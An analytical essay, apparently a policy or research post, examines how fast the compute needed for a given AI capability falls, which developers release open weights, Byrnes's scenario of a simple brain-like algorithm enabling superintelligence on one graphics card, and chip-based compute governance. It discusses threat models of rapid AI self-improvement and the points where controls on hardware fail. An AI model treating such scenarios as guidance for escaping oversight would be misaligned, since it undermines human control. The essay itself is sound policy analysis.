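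This is a calculation of computing needs, and nobody carried out the campaigns. It assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough, which Puri admits is not fully proven. There is some evidence for this assumption, since in one experiment Puri cites, models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. A fraudster also needs working accounts, a way to reach victims and a way to collect the money, none of which a better model supplies.

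Still, for fraud and propaganda the stronger premise 2 looks true already, and stricter limits on computing would not change that. For comparison, Puri measured ordinary workloads such as spam detection, customer call transcription and protein structure prediction. All of them needed more computing than any of the harmful campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also block these ordinary uses.

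### Who has to release the weights

These small models, like the large ones, came from developers with a great deal of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is about 1,800 years on the single card. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists 18 key open-weight releases between February 2023 and August 2026, all from eight developers: Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu and OpenAI. Reflection, NVIDIA and Amazon have since joined or returned, and at $30 million a model others will follow, but these are all companies that governments can find.

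A government can therefore regulate this route by setting rules for developers before they publish a model's weights. It could require tests, insist on a period of restricted access, or, as some proposals suggest, ban new open-weight models above a certain ability. But in August 2026, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models did not yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

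No such rule would affect the models already released. Anyone with enough hardware will be able to use K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 indefinitely, so prevention has failed for that level of ability. One country also couldn't stop future releases alone, because five of Lambert's eight developers are Chinese. If the US government stopped American releases, people could still download Chinese models, the best of which is about three months ahead of the best American one on Raschka's measure. But an individual who relies on copying will get next year's abilities only if a company trains a model that has them and its government lets it publish the weights.

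## How fast the computing power needed for a given capability falls

People who cannot download a sufficiently capable model could still train one if training became cheap enough, and premise 3 of the argument from simple code is that it soon will. Training gets cheaper partly because chips do more arithmetic per dollar each year, and partly because researchers find methods that need less arithmetic to reach the same level of ability. Researchers call the second improvement algorithmic progress, though it includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms. If one year's methods need 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain test score and the next year's need 10^23, algorithmic progress was tenfold that year.

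### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

Estimates of the yearly saving run from 3 times to 60 times, as Barnett notes in *The Closing Window*. The low figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who gathered results for about 200 language models published between 2012 and 2023. For each model they recorded the number of parameters, the number of training tokens, and the loss on standard collections of English text. They started from a formula that other researchers had found to fit such data:

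L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants. A larger network shrinks the second term and more data shrinks the third. To represent progress, Ho and colleagues let each parameter and token count for more each year, then chose the growth rates that best fitted the models. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, the two rates combine into one for compute. They found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), so it fell roughly threefold each year.

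The high figure comes from Scher (2025), *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Scher, like Barnett, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. For each of a dozen ability levels on an index that averages ten benchmarks, he identified the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, then measured how fast this record low fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall across the levels was 16-fold per year, while an average that gave more weight to levels with more data was nearly 60-fold.

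Estimates for single capability levels ranged from a 2-fold to a 30,000-fold fall per year, and so wide a range shows that the method is fragile. The 30,000 comes from a level that Grok 3 reached first, using a great deal of training compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less. Scher points out that nobody had improved training methods tenfold in that week. The estimated fall is still very steep if Grok 3 is left out, however. After weighing other studies, Scher expected a 20-fold fall per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200. A critic in the comments thought the method unreliable but still forecast a roughly 13-fold fall over the following year.

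The two studies measure different things. Ho and colleagues counted only pre-training, used data that ended in 2023, and judged models by how well they predicted text. Scher judged models by their benchmark scores after post-training, which had improved a great deal by 2025. He also included distilled models, which can need far less compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Scher calls what he measured "catch-up" progress, the rate at which the compute needed to repeat an existing result falls. The rate at which better methods push the frontier forward is separate and may be lower.

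Premise 3 is about catching up, so Scher's figure is more relevant. But it is based on companies that had stronger models to copy from, and it may overstate the abilities of newer models whose developers tuned them to the tests. His compute figures also mostly leave out post-training. This omission mattered little for the models he studied, but it would matter for a model like Beam, whose reinforcement learning took more chip time than its pre-training.

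Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, has since given a figure in between. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he estimates that the compute needed falls about 10-fold a year, counting all training compute, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He calls this a rough guess that could easily change. He also concedes that the 2024 study wrongly assumed all laboratories had equally good methods at any one time, which could have badly distorted its result. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed about 4-fold a year in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Almost everyone who has looked at the question thinks the compute needed falls at least severalfold a year for large models, but nobody can confidently give a much more precise figure.

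### What GPT-2 costs now

GPT-2 is a good test case because people have repeatedly trained models that match it. OpenAI's original run in 2019 used 32 chips for a week at $8 an hour each, or about $43,000, according to Karpathy, as quoted in Willison (2026). Karpathy's nanochat took about twelve hours to beat GPT-2 in 2025, but by the end of January 2026 it needed 3.04 hours on eight rented chips, or $73. Karpathy calculates that the cost has fallen 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold each year. Apidog's *Train your own ChatGPT* lists a later record of 1.65 hours, which would cost about $40 at the same rental rate.

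Part of that saving came from better chips. If the computation a dollar buys grew by a factor of 1.4 each year, a common estimate, then better chips account for a factor of about 10 over the seven years. That leaves a factor of nearly 60 for better methods and data, or about 1.8 each year.

Premise 3 already holds for GPT-2. Three hours on eight chips is about one day on a single chip, which anyone with a credit card can rent. But GPT-2 can barely hold a conversation, and better methods reduced the computing power needed each year by a factor well below the 3 that Ho and colleagues found, let alone 60.

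### Savings that appear only at large scale

Small models seem to benefit less from new methods than large ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated where the savings since 2012 had come from. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one improvement at a time with the older technique, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements saved less than a factor of two. Compared with an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced, multiplying the separate savings gives a factor of 21.7, but the actual combined saving was a factor of 7.9. Even with allowances for better data and other changes that the team did not test, small models had gained less than a factor of 100 in eleven years, or about 1.5 times a year. The rate that Ho and colleagues estimated implies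 a factor of 22,000 over the same period.

To explain the difference, the team trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The gap widened as the runs got larger. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the team took as typical of notable models in 2023, gives a total saving of about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year. Two changes, the transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more data, account for 88% of that saving on a logarithmic scale. Both save far more in large runs than in small ones.

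If this is right, AI research has helped someone with a single card much less than the headline figures imply. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for training runs of 10^16 FLOP, better methods may have cut the computing power needed by only a factor of 20 over a decade in which chips improved by a factor of 32. But the largest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters. Ho describes an earlier version of the work as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude", and the transformer's advantage might not keep growing at the same pace over that range.

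A later experiment used more compute and also found slow progress in small models. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han trained models on many combinations of public methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run. Over the period, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Methods and data together reduced it by a factor of 1.57 a year, slightly less than the 1.8 for nanochat. Patel and Han tested their models on fairly easy multiple-choice questions and might have found a different rate with programming problems.

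They also suggest that new model designs are valuable mainly because they let a company use more compute than it otherwise could. Many of the designs stop a very large training run from becoming unstable or running out of memory, which is very useful to a company with a hundred thousand chips but hardly helps a hobbyist.

Better data is easier to share. Anyone can download the 2025 dataset that Patel and Han used, in which most of the work of sorting good web pages from bad is already done. But AI companies also buy data that they never publish. According to Ho's essay, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion. Beren (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most progress comes from data. If so, the part of that progress that depends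 on purchased data will reach the public late or not at all.

### From 32,000 years to one

These rates make it possible to estimate when one person could repeat a frontier training run at home. At 10^14 operations a second, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take a single card about 32,000 years, so the compute it needs must fall by a factor of 32,000 for the run to take one year. If methods improve by a factor g each year, the number of years t that this takes is given by

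g^t = 32,000, so t = ln(32,000) / ln(g)

The last column of the table assumes that the owner also replaces the card as chips improve, by a factor of 1.4 a year.

| Yearly saving from methods | Where the rate comes from | Years, with the same card | Years, with newer cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 times | Dwarkesh Podcast, small models | 23 | 13 |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues | 9.4 | 7.2 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI, best guess | 4.5 | 3.9 |
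| 60 times | Scher, weighted average | 2.5 | 2.3 |

All of these figures assume that progress continues at a constant rate through about fifteen halvings, and that people outside the leading companies learn of the new methods. Their most doubtful assumption is that the efficiency gains still apply as the training run shrinks. A year on the card provides about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, enough to train a network of 5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. That network would have to match the strongest models of 2025 after training on less than a two-hundredth as much text as Beam. Ho and colleagues warn against inferring this from their work, which they say gives no compelling evidence that extremely small models can match much larger ones, now or in future, even with every modern technique.

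The 2.5-year figure is therefore hard to believe, because it assumes that one person with one card would progress at a rate measured on companies that were copying one another with thousands of chips. The 23-year figure may be too long, because it leaves out post-training, distillation and data that Patel and Han did not test. About a decade looks more plausible than either, though the evidence is also consistent with five years or twenty. Even at the slowest rate, one card would eventually be enough, unless progress stops or small networks have a limit that no method can overcome. A wholly new kind of algorithm could also bring the date forward suddenly, and we can't predict from past trends when anyone will find one.

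### A fixed budget against a growing one

By the time one card can repeat a training run from 2025, the leading companies will be training with more compute. The person with the card may still be far behind, depending on how much capability that extra compute adds. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that it will eventually add very little, so "meek" models, trained on small budgets, will come close to the best.

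Their argument starts from a formula for the lowest loss that a run of C FLOP can reach:

L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is the error that remains no matter how much compute anyone uses. The first term is the error that more compute can reduce. Because the exponent is small, ten times as much compute removes only about 30% of that error.

The model then compares two developers who both start with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 FLOP. One of them spends $1,000 on a training run every year, and the other multiplies the budget by 3.57 each year. Both benefit from better chips, which raise the compute per dollar 1.4 times a year, and from better methods, which make each operation count for 2.8 times as much. The effective compute of the small developer therefore grows 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 times a year, and that of the large developer grows 3.92 × 3.57 = 14 times a year. After t years the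 difference between their losses is

gap = 1070 × (10^20)^(−0.155) × [3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)]

The gap starts at zero, since both developers have the same budget in the first year. It grows at first because the large developer removes avoidable error much faster. After a while the large developer has little avoidable error left to remove, and the small one continues to improve. Setting the derivative of the gap to zero gives the time at which it is widest:

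t = ln[ln(14) / ln(3.92)] / (0.155 × ln(3.57)) ≈ 3.3 years

With these numbers, the gap peaks at about 0.20. After ten years it has fallen to about 0.09, even though the large developer is then spending about $340 million on each run and the small one still $1,000. With an older estimate of the exponent, 0.057, the gap would not peak until about ten years.

The evidence that the largest developers' advantage eventually shrinks is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that 2017 was the last year when $1,000 could train one of the best models. Counting from then, their main figures imply that this advantage over a $1,000 training run peaked around 2020. They had no good data on training costs to check this, so they used the number of parameters as a rough substitute. By that measure, the gap in test scores between small models and the best ones looked constant or even growing, a result they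 call inconclusive. They found clearer convergence between the best models overall and those that cost between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens to use. But large companies trained those models, so the result is weak evidence about what an individual could train.

Two models with nearly the same loss can also differ greatly in ability. The team points out that only a small share of the words in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, so a model that has learned to calculate has barely lower loss than one that hasn't. In a contest, such as between an attacker and a defender of the same network, a slight edge may decide who wins. The team is also unsure whether its model applies to reinforcement learning. It assumes that all developers are learning to predict the same body of human text, which contains only so much to learn. An AI that practises on tasks can learn things that no text contains,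 and it is not obvious that its progress would slow at the same rate. This is a serious limitation because much of the recent progress came from such practice, including Beam's large gains in programming after pre-training, which a formula for pre-training loss does not describe.

At their growth rates, the small developer falls further behind in years even while the gap in loss closes. The small developer's effective compute grows by a factor of 3.92 a year and the large one's by a factor of 14, so the small developer reaches the large one's year-T level in year 1.93 × T. A person who spends $1,000 a year therefore reaches the leader's fifth-year level after nearly ten years, and its tenth-year level after more than nineteen. The delay grows for as long as the leader's budget does.

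Both results are compatible with premise 3, which requires only that a fixed level of ability becomes cheap. If a danger begins at such a level, the leader's head start gives other people time to prepare. Other dangers come from having the strongest system, and in this model a person with $1,000 a year never catches up with the leader, although being behind may matter less and less.

### Whether limits on compute would slow new methods

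The savings come from research, which also takes compute. A government that restricted chips might therefore slow algorithmic progress too, and gain more time than the table suggests. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

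Many of the innovations took little computing power to develop. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips, which the single card in the table above could do in less than five days. A quarter of the innovations took almost no arithmetic, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and could be checked without training a whole model. Some of these still needed many chips at once. For example, ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training over many chips, needed hardware equivalent to about 50 NVIDIA H100s.

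Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have made with limited compute. Capping total operations at the number used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half the innovations, and so would capping hardware at eight H100s, which now train nanochat. He concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

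This evidence favors the argument from simple code, but it has limits. The count includes only published experiments and omits earlier failures. It also omits later work to check that a method still helped in larger models, which can take far more computing power than the original experiments. Ho's essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Conversely, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that the most valuable methods save little in small runs. If so, researchers under a strict cap might test such a method, see a modest gain and drop it.

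The inventions also differ greatly in importance, so losing half of them would not necessarily halve the progress. The transformer alone accounts for 72% of the reduction in computing power that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, again on a logarithmic scale. Its inventors could have worked under a tight cap, but most of its benefit came from the huge training runs that followed, which the cap would have prevented.

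Research is also using more compute. Barnett found that the compute used to develop a new method grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, excluding innovations that needed almost no arithmetic. If that continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s. A cap below that level might slow research noticeably, although researchers with less compute would presumably learn to do more with it.

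### AI systems that do AI research

All these forecasts would be too slow if AI systems took over the search for better methods, which they have begun to do. In March 2026, Karpathy let AI agents propose and test changes to nanochat for two days, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026). The agents found about 20 improvements, which together cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

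Prime Intellect gave agents a narrower task, which was to reduce the number of steps a small model needs to reach a given loss by changing only the optimizer and a few other settings. After about 10,000 training runs, the agents got the number down to 2,930, 2% below the human record of 2,990. This took about 14,000 hours of chip time, which at $3 an hour would have cost $42,000, almost exactly what OpenAI's original GPT-2 run cost. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, considers such public contests useful for tracking how much agents contribute, because human progress on the same task is on record.

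Evidence from the leading companies conflicts. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In October, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up of its own, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer them or contribute. At the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

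METR measured the growth of ability, which also depends on compute and spending, so its figure doesn't convert directly into a rate of algorithmic progress. But if algorithmic progress doubled in speed, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 9 each year instead of 3, and the 9.4 years in the table would shrink to 4.7.

Researchers disagree about how far this could go. Ho argues that a shortage of compute will probably hold AI researchers back, because the benefits of many improvements appear only in large runs, and puts the chance of a 100,000-fold saving in a single year at about 15%. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a limited supply of training data would slow such an acceleration but not stop it.

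Premise 3 also depends on who gets the new methods. The companies with the most chips can run the most AI systems as researchers, and they have strong reasons to keep the findings secret. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. If companies keep their methods secret, they speed up first, and everyone else waits for publication, a leak or an independent discovery. The wait may not be long, since anyone can set an open-weight model to work on the same problems, but someone with a single graphics card can test only small ideas on small models.

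## Whether an undiscovered algorithm could need only one graphics card

The right idea might still be enough, even if it is small and has been tested only on a small model. The forecasts above assume that researchers keep improving roughly their current methods, so that costs fall by some factor each year. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes instead expects a sudden break, when somebody discovers a different kind of learning algorithm, probably within 5 to 25 years. He thinks a single gaming card will then be about enough to train an AI as capable as a person. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field, to follow within about two years. If he is right, premises 2 and 3 will both come true almost at once.

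### Byrnes's argument

The argument has five steps.

1. A general learning algorithm exists, because people have one. A single brain design, which evolved for life on the savannah, was enough to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes credits the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as 100 million copies of roughly the same unit that start out random and learn.
2. The algorithm is fairly simple, since its design fits in the human genome.
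3. Language models lack it. They owe their abilities almost entirely to imitating human text, and their developers make up the difference with enormous amounts of compute and engineering.
4. Once somebody finds it, one consumer gaming card will be roughly enough to run a human-level AI at human speed, and also to train it from scratch.
5. Only about 0 to 30 person-years of research will separate the first impressive results from superintelligence.

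The last step is the most unusual. AI 2027, a widely read forecast of very rapid progress, puts the same work at millions of person-years, by Byrnes's reading. His reason is that a language model quickly gains many human abilities by copying people, and then has little left to copy. He compares his algorithm to AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero started from nothing, and once it could match a skilled human, it needed little further research to go far beyond one. Such an AI could also have more neurons than a person, run faster and make copies of itself.

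This would make regulation very difficult. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of actors around the world to be able to train a superintelligence. He thinks it would help only slightly if governments knew where every giant data center was and what code it was running. He expects researchers to use about ten H100s for perhaps a couple of weeks, which would cost about $10,000 at $3 an hour per chip. The one way he sees to slow things down is for a group with a long lead to keep the algorithm secret and use the lead for safety tests, which might gain months. Premise 1 would remain false while the algorithm stayed secret, however short the code was.

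### What a small genome implies

Carmack estimates that the brain's share of the genome is 40 megabytes, enough for a million lines of code at 40 bytes a line. A brain's design is therefore probably shorter than a web browser's code, but it could still be 5,000 times as long as microgpt.

Some of that design is useless to an AI. Byrnes gives the example of instructions for which muscles to contract when vomiting. One commenter on his essay objected that the genome isn't the whole program, because the cell and the womb also help to build a brain. Byrnes replied that the genome specifies this machinery too, which seems mostly right. A better objection is that a short program can still contain many separate ideas. Another commenter supposed that the brain relies on 20 innovations, which would easily fit in a short program. Evolution works by small steps, so each innovation was probably useful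 before the next one arrived. Researchers might also find them one at a time over many years, with AI improving gradually.

Byrnes answered that an incomplete set would do nothing that language models can't already do, so nobody would be impressed until the work was nearly finished. That may be true of office work, but it is less convincing for robots. An algorithm that let a robot get around an unfamiliar building as well as a rat can would be valuable long before the robot could talk, and Byrnes concedes that an early version might make money in robotics.

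The genome is also far too small to hold the equivalent of a frontier model's weights, as Patel (2026) points out in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, so people must acquire most of that equivalent during their lives. One of Byrnes's critics added that no brilliant person grew up without human contact. Byrnes replied that deaf children in Nicaragua who had never been exposed to a language with grammar created one among themselves. He thinks existing simulated worlds and internet access would probably give an AI enough experience to take the place of a childhood.

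So a short program is plausible, provided it has a rich world to learn from. But the length of the genome doesn't show how much computing the learning takes, just as the length of the perfect chess program doesn't show how long it would run.

### How much computing a brain does

The brain's low energy use makes one card seem plausible, but the comparison depends on how efficient the hardware is. A brain runs on about 20 watts, or 3,500 kilowatt-hours over twenty years, and a 500-watt gaming card would use that much in under ten months. If a brain gets a thousand times as many useful operations out of each joule as a chip does, the card would need a thousand times that long to do the same work. Nobody knows the true ratio, because nobody knows how much of the brain's activity counts as computation.

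One commenter guessed that a human lifetime of thinking takes about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which cost about $200,000 to rent in 2025 and would take 95 years on the single card in the earlier tables. Byrnes gives a lower estimate for training, a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. His example is GPT-4, which took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a thousandth would be 2 × 10^22. That would take six years on the single card, or about two months on ten H100s running at 40% of their peak speed. He bases the estimate on his views about what the brain computes but doesn't defend it in the essay, where he also writes that nobody knows how the cortex works.

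Memory is another problem. At one byte each, a brain's roughly 100 trillion connections would take 100 terabytes, and a large gaming card holds 32 gigabytes. One commenter made assumptions that favor Byrnes, with a hundredth as many connections and two bits for each, and still needed 250 gigabytes. That is too much for the gaming card, but a rented machine with eight data-center chips could hold it.

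Byrnes's case looks stronger on data. Frank (2023) notes that children master new games and devices with far less language data than even the smallest language models use. Patel estimates that people hear and read about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Beam's pre-training used 23.8 trillion, about 120,000 times as many.

A popular explanation is that a brain is simply a much larger network, since larger networks learn more from each example. Patel argues that size can't account for the difference. In the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, an infinitely large network removes the A term. If the developer had already divided compute between parameters and data in the best way, this reduces the data needed for the same loss by a factor of

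(1 + β/α)^(1/β) ≈ 8.5

with the commonly used values α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. A factor of 8.5 is very far from 120,000.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a June 2026 essay that disputes Byrnes's conclusion, offers other explanations. People bring a lot of knowledge to a new task. In one experiment, players finished a simple video game in under two minutes, but needed more than twenty when the experimenters disguised the ladders, monsters and other familiar objects. People may also learn by imagining what would happen, as a program called EfficientZero V2 does. On average, it beat the human benchmark on a set of Atari games after the equivalent of two hours of play, because it used a lot of computation to plan and to go back over its earlier games.

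Most of these ways of saving data use more compute. The essay concludes that the code for AGI may well fit in a few hundred lines, but that training would probably need at least a thousand times the compute of the best gaming card. If so, governments could still regulate AI by regulating compute, even if premise 1 is entirely true.

In the comments on that essay, Byrnes replied that imagined practice can't explain how people learn, because AlphaZero trained on 40 million games against itself and nobody has time to imagine that many. He and Patel both point out that people who cannot see or hear are just as intelligent as everyone else, so the amount of data from the senses can't be the main explanation either.

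These are good replies, but nobody has fully explained the difference in data that remains. Present methods are certainly wasteful. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that reinforcement learning on the longest chains of reasoning may yield less than one bit of information per 10,000 tokens. But a method that needs less data may not need less hardware. *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting*, by the writer Gwern, proposes that brains are hugely oversized networks that learn in an unusual way, and a network like that wouldn't fit on a gaming card. The amount of hardware an undiscovered algorithm might need covers a very wide range, with one card at the low end.

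### Why nobody has found it yet

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, has long argued that such sudden leaps are unlikely, because many people work on a valuable technology and a poor version usually arrives well before a good one. Byrnes concedes that leaps that could have come years earlier are rare in profitable technologies, though he offers a few exceptions, such as wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. He also compares the missing algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Nobody had found a proof even though a $1 million prize had been on offer for years, yet he thought the proof might be elegant.

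On November 20, 2026, seventeen months after Byrnes's essay, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

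The example still shows that a valuable answer can stay hidden for a long time, and a short proof may still be found. But the first proof was not an elegant trick, and it came from a leading company's model. The search for Byrnes's algorithm is also different, because if one card is enough, thousands of students and hobbyists have had suitable hardware for years. Their failure to find it is therefore stronger evidence against it than it would be for a method that needed a data center.

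Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gave the most detailed reply in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects that any new method will first appear in an inefficient version, perhaps combined with language models, and that a company with a huge cluster will make it work by brute force. Somebody would therefore use far more hardware to train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He put the chance at about 3% that a team with fewer than 32 H100s would go from unimpressive results to superintelligence in under two weeks, ahead of any larger group. That scenario is more extreme than Byrnes's two years, so the 3% doesn't apply to Byrnes's whole view. Greenblatt also disputed the comparison with AlphaZero, estimating that a Go program needs 30 to 300 times as much compute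 to get from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play.

Byrnes replies that progress would be gradual only if something held it back, and he can't see what would. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he argues that the core learning algorithm of language models has become less than ten times as efficient since 2018, apart from the transformer and one correction to how developers balanced model size against data. He takes this as weak evidence that researchers quickly get close to the best a given method can do. The history of the transformer supports Greenblatt, since Gundlach and colleagues found that its advantage over older networks was modest in small runs and grew with scale. If the next method behaves similarly, its first dangerous version will appear in a large data center, which a government could watch, and a version that needs only a gaming card will come later.

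Another commenter noted that several alternatives to the transformer, including Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM, perform about as well as it does but not much better, which might mean that they all face the same bottleneck. Someone replied that the bottleneck may be their shared approach, which is learning to predict human text. If most progress comes from data, as Beren argues, these designs would perform about equally well whatever their internal structure. Their similar performance is a reason to doubt that another text predictor will save much compute, but it is hardly any evidence about algorithms that learn in some other way.

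### Whether language models will stall

In the third step of his argument, Byrnes predicted that language models will never reach superintelligence, whatever their developers add to them. He declined to argue for this in the essay and expected events to settle the matter "quite soon".

Language models have kept improving since then. In 2025, a commenter who works with mathematics complained that OpenAI's o3 got at least 95% of nontrivial proofs wrong. By the end of 2026, Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of ability and attributed it to reasoning models.

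Mathematics is a favorable case, though, because a computer can check proofs and so provide endless practice. Byrnes says language models will never, for example, write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. Patel thinks models improve mainly because companies pay for enormous amounts of practice material, with hundreds of experts for each new skill. A founder keeps meeting problems for which nobody has prepared practice material. So language models could keep improving quickly and still learn far less efficiently than people do. Their record is strong evidence against a general stall, but only weak evidence against the existence of a better algorithm.

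It may even bring the discovery closer. Byrnes expected language models to remain research tools, like search engines, but that now seems to underestimate what they can contribute. Who finds the algorithm matters for regulation, though Byrnes says he hardly cares, since the danger comes afterwards. If AI systems find it, they will probably be working for one of the few companies with the most chips. That company could keep the algorithm secret for a while, but governments already know where these companies are.

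### What would count as early evidence

Clear evidence for the hypothesis may come late. Byrnes expects the new method to look like an obscure research topic until two years or less before superintelligence, so anyone who waits for an impressive product will have little time left. Smaller results could provide some evidence sooner.

One possible test, from the discussion of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, is whether an algorithm can learn to drive a real car in 30 hours after the equivalent of 18 years spent exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading. Byrnes argues that no existing algorithm can do this. His opponent gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, but expects it to need more than a thousand times the memory of a Tesla's onboard computer. Success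 in the test would be strong evidence for Byrnes if it took only a handful of chips, but would support his opponent if it took a data center.

A cortex simulation that did useful work would be more direct evidence, since existing simulations are toy models. So would a group of AIs that invented a full grammatical language without exposure to one, as the Nicaraguan children did. The amount of compute they used would matter as much as the result. The same essay describes a small model that learned language 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast after first training on patterns from simple artificial worlds. Data and compute requirements can therefore fall together, but Byrnes's argument requires a thousandfold improvement.

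Byrnes's argument would be weaker if methods that learn from little data kept needing large clusters, or if new kinds of AI started out weak and improved over several years. A language model that built a billion-dollar company unaided would refute his third step. Greenblatt thinks the huge investment in AI is already evidence for gradual progress, enough to shift the odds by about two to one, because the gradual view predicted it better than the theory of a sudden breakthrough. A few more years without a breakthrough would prove little, since Byrnes's range extends to 25 years and he doesn't rule out a longer wait.

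## Control of computing hardware and the point at which it fails

Unless somebody finds an algorithm like the one Byrnes expects, training a leading model will still take tens of thousands of specialized chips. Premise 4 is that governments can't control private activity on ordinary hardware, so it doesn't cover those chips. Even if a government can't keep a 200-line program off the internet, it may be able to decide who gets 100,000 processors that each cost as much as a car. This is the main counterargument to premise 4, and its supporters call this control over chips compute governance.

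### Why chips are easier to control than code

The best-known case for controlling computing hardware is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by nineteen researchers, several of them at OpenAI. It attributes four properties to compute. Compute is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a large data center that draws a lot of power. It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to deliver a chip. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count the chips and look up how many operations per second each one performs. Its supply chain is also concentrated, since only a few companies carry out the hardest steps.

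Governments can't yet make full use of these properties. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of monitoring or controlling chips by how close they are to working. Some already work. Cloud companies record which chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. Electricity meters and infrared images can reveal a large undeclared site. But power use alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and nobody has published how often such a test would raise a false alarm. Software that also analyzes network traffic and memory use has recognized AI training with 95% accuracy, though only on computers whose operators had no reason to hide it.

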